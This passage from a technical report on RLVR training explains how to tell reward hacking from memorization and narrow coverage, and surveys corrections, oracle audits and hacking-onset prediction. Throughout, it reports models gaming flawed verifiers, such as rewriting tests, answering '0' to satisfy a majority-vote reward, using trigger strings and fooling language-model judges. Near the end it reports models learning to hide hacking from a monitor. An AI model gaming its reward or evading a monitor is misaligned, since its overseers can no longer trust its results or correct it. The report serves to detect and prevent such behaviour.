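An exactly calculated score can mislead in a similar way. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on real access policies from public software projects. The model that had learned to pad its explanations cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702, about the lowest of any model. Yet its combined score of 0.779 was the highest, ahead of 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward, though the intervals overlapped, so this ranking could be chance. Only the separate precision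 and recall figures showed that the padding had carried over to the new task.

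## Telling hacking from a narrow training distribution

A developer may track only training reward and oracle accuracy on held-out prompts. If the reward is much higher, the policy may be exploiting the verifier, or it may have learned to solve the training prompts correctly without improving on other prompts. Both effects widen the gap, so the developer can't tell from the gap alone which one is responsible.

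### Splitting the total gap

Oracle accuracy on the training prompts separates the two effects:

m(training) − a(held-out) = [m(training) − a(training)] + [a(training) − a(held-out)]

The first bracket is the verifier gap, g = m − a, on the training prompts. The second is the generalization gap. Here are two invented runs with the same total gap of 0.37:

| | Verifier, training prompts | Oracle, training prompts | Verifier, held-out prompts | Oracle, held-out prompts | Verifier gap (training) | Generalization gap |
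|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Narrow training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

In the hacking run, almost all of the gap between training reward and oracle-checked accuracy is already present on the training prompts. In the narrow run, the policy gets nearly all of its training reward from correct answers, and the gap appears only on different prompts.

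The verifier's score on held-out prompts also distinguishes hacking from a narrow training distribution. An exploit that works on any prompt keeps earning reward on new ones, so the score stays at 0.93. A policy with narrow skills fails on new prompts and the verifier detects most of the failures, so the score drops to 0.60. This check is useful when the developer can't run the oracle on training prompts, since it only requires running the verifier on prompts that the oracle has already scored.

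False positive rates separate the two runs more clearly than gaps do. Even with constant error rates, the gap widens as accuracy falls, so some widening on held-out prompts is normal. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the false positive rate is f = g / (1 − a), where g is the gap and a is the oracle-checked accuracy. In the hacking run, f is 0.35/0.40, or 88%, on training prompts and 83% on held-out ones. In the narrow run, f is only 5% on held-out prompts.

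The generalization gap is also harder to measure precisely, because the two scores it compares come from different prompts. With 1,000 independent responses for each score, the 95% margin of error in the narrow run is about 3.4 points.

### Two kinds of held-out prompts

A generalization gap can itself have two causes. The policy may have memorized answers to particular prompts, or it may have learned a real skill that covers only the kind of problem in the training set. Telling them apart takes two held-out sets. One contains new prompts from the training distribution, for instance a random tenth of the dataset that the developer set aside before training. The other contains prompts from outside it, such as another topic or task type. The narrow run above could be either of these:

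| | Oracle, training prompts | Oracle, new prompts from the same distribution | Oracle, prompts from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized prompts | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Narrow coverage | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

With only the outside set, the two rows look identical. With only the same-distribution set, the second policy looks fine.

Prompts from outside the training distribution may be harder, so the developer should score the starting model on them too. A final score of 0.58 on these prompts means that training helped a little if the starting model scored 0.50, but made the model worse if it scored 0.70.

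### Held-out losses when the success check is sound

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of held-out set in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a computer-security task. A program confirms success by looking for a random secret that the model can read only after completing the task, so false passes should be very rare.

Their training tasks came from ten generators. The validation tasks came from the same generators, but with details such as names and file locations drawn from separate pools. They compared four rewards: success alone, success plus a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, success plus a bonus for low running time, and success plus both bonuses. A round is one call to the model plus the actions it requests. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with 100 held-out attempts every 100 steps.

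| Reward | Held-out success at selected checkpoint | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% (step 200) | 83% |
| Plus round bonus | 90% (step 400) | 75% |
| Plus running-time bonus | 90% (step 300) | 87% |
| Plus both | 87% (step 200) | 79% |

Success on the training tasks stayed high throughout, and Normann and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. With 100 attempts per checkpoint, the only individual drop clearly larger than chance is the 15-point one. The average drop of almost 8 points exceeds its margin of error of about 5, but the starting figure is inflated because it comes from the best of ten checkpoints. The average decline across the four policies is therefore probably real but smaller than measured. Three of the four still finished above the 76% success rate they had before reinforcement learning.

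Overfitting may not fully explain the largest drop. Normann and colleagues suspect that the round bonus was a flawed proxy, because it rewarded policies for trying familiar solutions before looking for evidence that they would work. Every success was still real, so an oracle that checked only success would show no verifier gap.

The final test used a separate benchmark that included one type of task deliberately left out of training. The chosen policy succeeded in all ten attempts on each of the ten scenarios related to its training, but in only two of ten on the omitted type. This is consistent with narrow training coverage, although the evidence comes from a single scenario. Before reinforcement learning, the model had failed all ten attempts at the omitted type, so training had failed to add the skill rather than destroyed it.

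### Training on the test set as a comparison

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured memorization in another way. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another on its test set, then scored both on the test set. They call the second copy the "oracle", which has nothing to do with an oracle in the sense of a trustworthy check. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

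OPG = (accuracy when trained on the test set − accuracy when trained on the training set) / accuracy when trained on the test set

Both models answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty between the two sets cancel out, which they don't in an ordinary generalization gap.

For models trained with GRPO, the OPG was close to zero, ranging from −0.8% to 1.1% across four benchmarks and two model sizes. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.0% whichever set it had trained on, up from 68.8% before training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, produced much larger gaps. On MATH, the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model was 35%, even when its training set included worked solutions.

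Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can no longer measure how well reinforcement learning generalizes. A more favourable reading is that the policies memorized very little and learned whatever the two sets had in common. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning cannot memorize, because their standard recipe made only five passes over the data. On either reading, a good score on new prompts from the same distribution is weak evidence about coverage.

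To test coverage, they grouped a large collection of problems by text similarity and trained on 2,000 problems from one region of it. They then measured the gain over the untrained model on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distance from that region.

| Model | Gain on closest set (points) | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
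| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is good evidence that the gains were local. The reversal at the far end is weaker evidence, because it amounts to two or three problems out of 80.

An average can hide the same weakness. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, and the models' overall accuracies ranged only from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the models trained on other levels scored an average of 9.1 points below the model trained on that level. On the three easiest levels, the same gap was 1.4 to 3.6 points. Memorization could explain part of the difference, since each model's score on its own level came from problems it had trained on.

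### Early saturation of the training reward

A training log alone may contain warning signs of memorization. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models under three kinds of weak supervision: very few training problems, wrong reference answers, and rewards computed without reference answers. They defined the saturation step as the first step at which mean training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run.

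Trained on only eight maths problems with correct references, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 29.7 points in that time. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps, stopped improving after a gain of 10.8 points, and needed at least 512 problems to generalize meaningfully. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models that saturate quickly are memorizing.

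They also had a language model judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer. Among correct answers to the training problems, Llama's reasoning supported the answer much less often than Qwen's, as one would expect if Llama had memorized many of the answers. Pairs of judges agreed only moderately to substantially (kappa 0.65 and 0.75).

The comparison between the two families exaggerates the difference in learning. The Llama model was already instruction-tuned, so it probably had less to gain from learning the answer format, and Qwen's maths models may have seen MATH-500 before. A second experiment avoids this problem by using only Llama-3.2-3B. Rahman and colleagues trained the base model further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. The resulting model took longer to saturate in reinforcement learning and improved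 more on held-out problems under all three handicaps. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not have this effect.

Either memorization or hacking can make the training reward saturate early. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier that accepted approximate answers was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so its reward also levelled off early. To tell the two apart, the developer still has to run an oracle on the model's answers to the training prompts.

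The rewards without references provide a real case of hacking for comparison. One of them gave a response full marks if it matched the most common answer among 16 samples. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions, in one case after correctly calculating a mass of 68.4 grams. All the samples agreed, so the reward was 1. Answering 0 doesn't depend on the prompt, so it would earn the same reward on held-out questions.

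### Memorized label errors

Hacking and memorization can also combine. Suppose 30% of the references in a small training set are wrong, and the policy sees each prompt so often that it learns to give the recorded answer 95% of the time, whether or not that answer is correct. Its training reward is 0.95, but its oracle accuracy on the same prompts is about 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67. Suppose also that on held-out prompts with checked references, its average verifier reward is 0.60 and its oracle accuracy is 0.58.

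The total gap is again 0.37, made up of a verifier gap of 0.28 and a generalization gap of 0.09. The value of f is about 85% on training prompts, which looks like hacking, but only 5% on held-out prompts, because the policy has learned no trick that works elsewhere.

This comparison works only if the held-out references have been checked. If 30% of them were wrong too, the verifier would reject most correct answers to those prompts, and its score would drop to around 0.41 plus any accidental matches. The resulting negative gap would come from the reference errors, so it couldn't be used to judge what the policy had learned.

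A developer can confirm the diagnosis without retraining. If wrong answers passed because they matched incorrect references, correcting those references and re-scoring the saved responses closes the gap. Responses that exploit the checking software would still pass after the correction. Leaky test suites also have errors specific to individual tasks, as in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, but new tasks with weak tests have their own leaks, so a verifier gap can persist on held-out tasks.

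Memorization needs repetition, so small training sets are more at risk. Rahman and colleagues ran 496 updates with 64 prompts each, so each problem came up almost 4,000 times in the runs with eight problems and 15 or 16 times in the runs with 2,048.

The closest evidence for memorized label errors comes from their runs with wrong references. They took 2,048 problems and, for a chosen share of them, replaced the reference with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which stayed fixed throughout training. Higher shares usually led to lower training rewards. For Llama on maths, though, the reward curves were nearly identical at every share, while held-out accuracy was lower when half or more of the references were wrong. A policy that earns its usual reward when most references are wrong must be giving many wrong answers, which creates a verifier gap on the training prompts.

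Rahman and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the wrong answers. But the wrong references were mistakes the model already tended to make, so the policy could have earned the reward by making them more consistently, without memorizing any particular prompt. It saw each prompt 15 or 16 times, which left limited room for memorization. To decide between the explanations, one could score the trained policy on held-out prompts, using the starting model's common mistakes as the references. If the trained policy gives those answers more often than the starting model did, it has learned a habit.

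A second study, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tracked accuracy on mislabelled prompts directly. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems, half of them with wrong reference answers, and checked whether the policy's most common answer to each problem was truly correct. At first, accuracy rose at a similar rate on both halves, even though the reward on the mislabelled half favoured wrong answers or none at all. They attribute this to shared parameters, since learning to solve the correctly labelled problems also helps with the others. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled half fell behind.

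That lag is weak evidence that the policy memorized errors. Memorization would produce it, but right answers to mislabelled prompts earn no reward, so progress on those prompts should slow even without memorization. The design also limits what the policy could memorize. Yang and colleagues call a wrong reference active if the policy sometimes produces that answer, and inactive otherwise. Their inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely ever to write. The active ones were wrong answers drawn from the policy's current rollouts, so they were not fixed to the prompt in advance.

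The untrained model averaged 24.8% accuracy on six maths benchmarks. Training with 90% active wrong labels lowered this to 21.7%, while training with 90% inactive wrong labels still raised it to 36.2%.

Other work shows that parts of the mechanism are possible. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models retain wrong facts they produced during reinforcement learning, most strongly on the hardest questions. Adding a KL penalty reduced the paper's memorization score by only 0.52 points on average. However, the models had invented these facts rather than learning them from wrong references that a verifier rewarded.

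*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that models trained on arithmetic with some wrong labels learned the wrong labels faster than the right ones. They reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, and only later improved on new problems. A model can therefore memorize errors and still learn a general skill. But that result appears to come from supervised learning, where every label affects training, even if the model would never have produced it.

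The evidence for memorized label errors in RLVR is thus indirect. A direct test would assign fixed wrong reference answers to a small set of prompts, measure true accuracy on those prompts, and check whether the gap between verifier reward and true accuracy disappears on new prompts.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization can produce the same four scores as narrow training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it and went competently to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues collected further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and stressed that this can happen even when the reward is correct.

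This is not reward hacking, because the game never rewarded the agent for missing the coin. A verifier and an oracle would agree both before and after the coin moved, so the verifier gap would stay near zero. The failure also differs from an ordinary lack of skill, because the agent could still run, jump and avoid obstacles but used those abilities to reach the wrong place.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish goal misgeneralization from narrow coverage, since both lower accuracy outside the training distribution. The developer has to examine the failures and count how many achieve the same unintended goal. The most informative prompts are those where the intended goal and the suspected one lead to different answers, as in the levels with the moved coin.

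Chen and colleagues ran a similar test. They rewrote MATH problems to each state a false rule, such as a changed order of operations, and accepted only answers that followed it. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems. In one example it ignored the new rule and calculated as usual. That looks like a competent policy following the wrong rule, but they did not test the model on these problems before reinforcement learning, so it may well have already had the habit.

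### Which remedy fits which diagnosis

If the verifier gap is large on both training and held-out prompts, the developer should repair or replace the verifier, because adding prompts would only give the policy more places to use the exploit. If the gap appears only on training prompts with wrong references, the developer should correct the references and can leave the checking software alone. Yang and colleagues automated part of this correction by replacing a reference with the policy's most common answer once that answer was stable and becoming more frequent. With half the labels wrong and active, this raised average maths accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%.

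When the verifier gap is small but accuracy drops on new prompts from the same distribution, a better verifier won't help. The remedy is to use more distinct prompts, make fewer passes over each one, or stop training earlier. Normann and colleagues' best checkpoints came at steps 200 to 400 of 1,000. The team identified these checkpoints by testing on held-out tasks, since success on the training tasks did not show when to stop.

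The remedy for narrow coverage is more kinds of task. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 programs that each generate one type of problem and check the answers. With 50 of the programs set aside for testing, training on more of the others consistently improved accuracy on those 50. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 raised its average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.49 points with more than three times the computing power. The two runs also differed in how problem difficulty was chosen, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

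Variety within a task can also matter. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 100 to 500 counting, graph and spatial problems. Sets of mixed difficulty were up to five times as sample-efficient as easy ones. The mixed sets also differed in other ways, such as graph size and number of steps, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

Adding more of the same tasks would not fix goal misgeneralization. In the video game, a thousand new levels with the coin at the end would still reward running to the end. The training set needs levels where the coin is somewhere else.

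## Reducing the harm of verifier errors

The right remedy depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors at once. Most studies had tested their method against only one kind.

### Correcting rewards for random errors

If errors are random and the developer knows f and n, the true reward can be estimated from the observed one. A right response earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns f. Cai and colleagues subtract f and divide by the difference between the two:

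corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / (1 − f − n)

Averaged over the verifier's random errors, the corrected reward is (1 − n − f)/(1 − f − n) = 1 for a right response and (f − f)/(1 − f − n) = 0 for a wrong one. These averages equal the true rewards, so this method, called the backward correction, gives an unbiased reward.

A single corrected reward can still be far from the truth, especially when J is small:

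| Verifier | J | Corrected reward for a pass | Corrected reward for a fail | Standard deviation for a right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.1, n = 0.2 | 0.7 | +1.29 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| f = 0.3, n = 0.4 | 0.3 | +2.33 | −1.00 | 1.63 |
| f = 0.4, n = 0.5 | 0.1 | +6.00 | −4.00 | 5.00 |

The variance is n(1 − n)/J² for right responses and f(1 − f)/J² for wrong ones, so it grows rapidly as J approaches 0. Estimating the average reward of right responses with the same precision takes about 77 times as many right responses with the last verifier as with the first.

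Standard GRPO would cancel this correction. The corrected reward is a linear function of the observed one, so subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. Cai and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with a fixed scale. They also subtract the average corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group, which leaves

(observed reward − average observed reward of the others) / J

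The false positive rate no longer appears, and J only changes the size of the update, so Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction restores the strength of the signal but magnifies the noise by the same factor.

Dividing by a small J can make training unstable, and f is often hard to estimate. The forward correction avoids both problems by replacing each rollout's advantage with a fixed weight, which is n if the rollout passed and −(1 − n) if it failed. With n = 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A right response passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If f = 0.1, a wrong response has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training lowers the probability of wrong responses, and that probability shifts to right ones. The developer doesn't need to know f, as long as J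 is positive.

This weight is the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − n. As Cai and colleagues note, subtracting a constant does not change the average update if clipping is inactive, so in theory the average update has the right direction even if the estimate of n is wrong. The constant does affect individual updates. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, GRPO gives each one a weight of zero, whereas the forward correction gives each one a weight of −0.8, which makes them all less likely.

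Cai and colleagues tested both corrections on mathematics, flipping verdicts at random with f = 0.1 and n = 0.2. With Qwen and Llama models, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training without flipped verdicts, on average across six benchmarks. Wrong estimates of the error rates hardly affected results with the forward correction, but the backward correction did worse when the estimates were too high.

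The uncorrected runs did surprisingly badly, though. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, noisy training without correction cut accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%, while either correction kept it near 74%. Random errors at J = 0.7 should only slow learning, as they did in Rad and colleagues' experiment. The uncorrected runs may have been unstable for some other reason, which would make the corrections look more effective than they are. This could be GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which both corrections drop. Cai and colleagues did not include an uncorrected run without that division in their comparison.

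A harder test by Cai and colleagues raises the same doubt. They set f to 0.2 and varied n by answer format, using 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for every format. The model scored 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction, about the same as the 31.6% it scored with an ordinary rule-based checker and no added errors.

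In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues tested a similar correction, also applied after GRPO's normalisation. Without correction, random flips had lowered their models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real reward models as verifiers, the correction gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics. The method needs a labelled set of responses to estimate the error rates, and the estimated f will be too low if the policy's own mistakes are harder to spot than the wrong responses in that set. The 6.7-point gain is also close to the 6 points that the noisy baseline recovered when the researchers restored clipping.

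### Why these corrections fail on wrong reference answers

Both corrections rely on averaging over random errors, but a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time its prompt is used, so averaging doesn't remove it. With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, the backward correction always gives a right response to that prompt a reward of −0.14 and a response that matches the wrong reference a reward of +1.29. Both corrections preserve the order of the observed rewards, so neither can rank the right answer above the wrong one that passed.

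Using the dataset's average error rate doesn't help, because no prompt has that rate. The error rate n is 1 on a mislabelled prompt and may be close to 0 on a correctly labelled one. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhu and Kang's experiments the forward correction failed even with the true noise rates. Only rechecking the labels worked there. That takes skilled labour, but it can help even with a few hundred examples, as it did in their database experiment.

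The same limit applies when a response's style affects the verdict. Cai and colleagues show that a bias then remains, equal to the covariance between the weight and the direction of the update among equally correct responses. They recommend combining the correction with a verifier that is harder to fool. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

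When a rule-based checker errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, a developer can send its rejections to a more flexible judge. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to do this. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Huang and colleagues combined rules with a model judge and gained 2.3 points, but training took 25.7% longer.

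A second opinion can lower n but never f. Let f₁ and n₁ be the rule-based checker's rates, and f₂ and n₂ the judge's rates on the responses that the checker rejected. The combined rates are

f = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂ and n = n₁ · n₂

The checker measured on MATH-500 has f₁ = 0 and n₁ = 0.104. If the judge has f₂ = 0.05 and n₂ = 0.2, the combined n falls to about 0.02, f rises to 0.05 and J improves from 0.90 to 0.93. But if the policy is right only 10% of the time, the judge recovers right answers in 0.8% of rollouts and passes wrong ones in 4.5%. By the learning equation, the policy learns about 15% more slowly than with the rules alone. At 80% accuracy, it learns about 15% faster. The judge is therefore most useful on prompts that the policy can often solve. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues did not report TinyV's own false positive rate.

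Cai and colleagues used less compute by sending TinyV only a random 10% of rejections, which they called appeals. They multiplied the number of overturned verdicts by ten to estimate how many correct answers the rules had rejected. This gave a running estimate of n for the forward correction. The table shows average pass@1 on the six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Language-model judge only | Rules plus appeals | Rules, appeals and forward correction |
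|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method beat the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points, while appeals alone did worse than the rules for three of the four models. This doesn't contradict the results of Xu and colleagues, because they re-checked every rejection, and re-checking only a tenth leaves most false negatives in place.

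TinyV may also have passed many wrong answers. For the smallest Qwen model with appeals alone, 8.1% of rollouts went to appeal, and TinyV overturned 22.9% of those verdicts. If appeals covered 10% of rejections, the rule-based checker must have rejected about 81% of rollouts, and the share overturned implies a false-negative rate n near 50%. Huang and colleagues found rates of 7% to 14% for similar checkers, so either this checker was unusually strict or TinyV was too lenient. An inflated n might do little harm to the forward correction, which is insensitive to it, but every wrong answer that TinyV passes on appeal is rewarded.

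### Oracle checks against exploitable errors

Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the flawed verifier with an oracle on some training steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the oracle was used every 10 steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps. With 256 rollouts per step, a 500-step run would need 12,800 oracle checks if the oracle were used every 10 steps and 64,000 if it were used every 2.

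The difference makes sense given how the two failures arise. On a plateau, nearly every response passes the flawed verifier, so training steps scored by the verifier have almost no effect. The policy learns only from the steps scored by the oracle, at about a tenth of the normal pace. During a collapse, the verifier's steps reinforce bad responses. The oracle's steps can reverse this only while the policy still gives some right answers, because a group of responses that are all wrong provides no learning signal when scored accurately.

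Using the oracle on every second step also means a trigger earns a false pass only half the time. In the earlier experiments, the "python" trigger did not take over at that rate. Yet even with the oracle, the policy kept producing the trigger. The oracle doesn't penalise a right answer for containing the trigger, so the problem might return if a developer then stopped using the oracle.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses oracle checks more selectively. An audit shows whether an accepted response is correct, and training then lowers the probability of the false passes found. The obvious method, subtracting a multiple of the gradient of their probability from the update, can also make correct answers less likely because responses share parameters. In a small simulation, it initially lowered the probability of both false passes and correct answers.

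The projected audit correction in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* removes the part of that change that would alter the pass rate:

u = −λ · (∇p_H − [(g · ∇p_H) / ‖g‖²] · g)

Here g is the gradient of the mean reward, p_H is the probability of an audited false pass, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Since u is perpendicular to g, small steps along u leave the pass rate unchanged. If the verifier never rejects right answers and the audits cover all false passes, the pass rate equals the probability of a right answer plus p_H. So when the correction lowers p_H, the probability of a right answer must rise by the same amount.

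Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and ∇p_H = (0.5, 0.3). The gradient for right answers is g − ∇p_H = (0.5, −0.3). With λ = 1, the simple correction lowers the probability of false passes at a rate of 0.34 and that of right answers at a rate of 0.16. The projected correction lowers the probability of false passes at a rate of 0.09 and raises that of right answers at the same rate. Because the ordinary reward update raises the probability of false passes at a rate of 0.5, the projected correction produces a net decline only if λ exceeds about 5.6.

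In the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% of responses right, the projected correction reached 97.2% by auditing every accepted response and 95.2% by auditing a random quarter of them. A quarter was probably enough because every prompt offered the same exploit, so each audited false pass also helped suppress the others. Weak unit tests, which let through a different mistake on each task, would be a harder case. The theory assumes that the audits are accurate. If the verifier rejects some right answers, reducing false passes no longer guarantees more right answers.

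Some defences need no oracle during training, but they target a known exploit. Wu and Tang used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a pattern in a model's internal activations that tracked its shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi report that reducing the advantage of rollouts with this pattern cut Phi-4-mini-instruct's test-rewriting rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. Its LeetCode success rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, still below the 15.2% of the version trained without access to the tests. Suppressing the pattern only during generation left the rewriting rate at 72.3%.

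### Repairing the verifier

A developer who knows where a verifier is weak can fix it directly. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi report removing about half of the false-positive mass by repairing the 18 test suites that did worst in the audit before training. Since the weak tests had barely affected held-out accuracy, the repair mainly makes the training reward a better measure of success.

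Repairs can introduce false negatives, as Rajan's extra tests did, so developers should run every new test against a known correct answer. Rajan also built an automated repair loop that ran its tests in an isolated software container and fixed 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60.

Developers can harden language-model judges by training them on the strings that fool them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which this training reduced the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. But a new search found other strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The experiment tested only one pairing of policy and judge, so it is unclear how well the defence would work with others.

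### Using the gap during a run

If oracle checks cost too much for training, a developer can still use them to decide when to stop. Suppose a run produces these checkpoints:

| Step | Mean reward (m) | Oracle accuracy (a) | Gap (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Between steps 200 and 300, reward rises by 18 points while accuracy falls by 8, which is a reason to stop training and return to step 200. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would select the less accurate of the last two, and choosing the one with the smallest gap between reward and accuracy would select a policy that has learned little. The developer should choose the checkpoint by oracle accuracy on held-out prompts and use the gap to investigate what went wrong afterward.

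A developer could also audit more responses when reward rises but accuracy doesn't, for example 1,000 instead of the routine 200. At 50% accuracy, this reduces the 95% margin of error from about 7 percentage points to 3. The developer could then read the rewarded responses that the oracle rejects to see whether they share an exploit or match wrong reference answers. Resuming training from an earlier checkpoint without fixing the cause would probably lead to the same failure.

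The checks have to be frequent, because a first check at step 100 would have come too late in the arithmetic runs that rewarded approximate answers. In a run with 256 rollouts per step, scoring 200 responses every 10 steps means checking about 8% of the rollouts.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints also inflates its score. If 20 checkpoints are all 50% accurate and the developer scores each on a separate sample of 1,000 responses, the highest-scoring one will appear to be about 53% accurate by chance. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias.

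### Keeping one check out of training

An oracle that supplies the reward can't also measure accuracy independently. The mean reward and the measured accuracy are then the same number, so the gap between them is zero however many wrong answers the oracle accepts. Using the oracle on only some steps weakens the problem but doesn't remove it, because those steps still reward any wrong answer the oracle accepts. The projected audit correction shifts probability towards accepted responses that pass the audit, including any wrong ones the auditor accepts.

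A developer who uses an oracle in training needs a separate check to measure accuracy, preferably one that makes different mistakes from the oracle. This check can be slow because it only has to score a sample. Hundreds of human labels could be enough to measure accuracy, even if training would require tens of thousands.

The same applies to a monitor that looks for hacking. If its verdict enters the reward, training favours both honest solutions and hacks that the monitor misses. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues on models that learned to hide their hacking from such a monitor. *SimHack* instead tries to predict hacking before training begins, so that a developer can choose a safer set-up.

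### Predicting when hacking will begin

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Their simulator gives each training prompt three probabilities, for a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes from these probabilities and updates the probabilities using effects learned from real runs. Hacking on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others.

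The simulator was fitted to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B on LeetCode problems where the model could supply its own test function. It then predicted the onset of reward hacking for the larger Qwen3-4B under eight training set-ups that differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

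In one of the eight set-ups, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached the threshold, in which case Deng and colleagues recorded the final step as its onset. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still about half that of the five real runs.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 hours each. The developer also has to measure the larger model's starting behaviour, which Deng and colleagues did by sampling 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems. After that, each simulation takes almost no compute.

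The onset of hacking depended on more than the initial hacking rate. Hacking began earlier with more rollouts per prompt, perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. It also began early when the easiest problems came first. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick four hand-designed prompt orders. In real training, these orders delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. One of the standard orders put the most hack-prone problems first, so the improvement over a random order may be smaller. The chosen orders also raised accuracy without hacking, measured before the onset, by 4.7% in relative terms.

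A later onset gives the policy more time to learn the task but doesn't close the loophole. A developer should check the gap before the predicted step, because half the rollouts are already hacks by then. The 20th percentile of the simulated onsets is a more cautious guide, since only a fifth of the simulated runs reach the threshold earlier.

The evidence covers two loopholes in coding tasks and two sizes of one model family, and most of the tests use only one of the loopholes. The simulator works only for prompts from the same pool as its reference runs. It also needs a detector that can label hacks in those runs, so it cannot predict when an exploit will begin if the developer cannot yet recognise that exploit.
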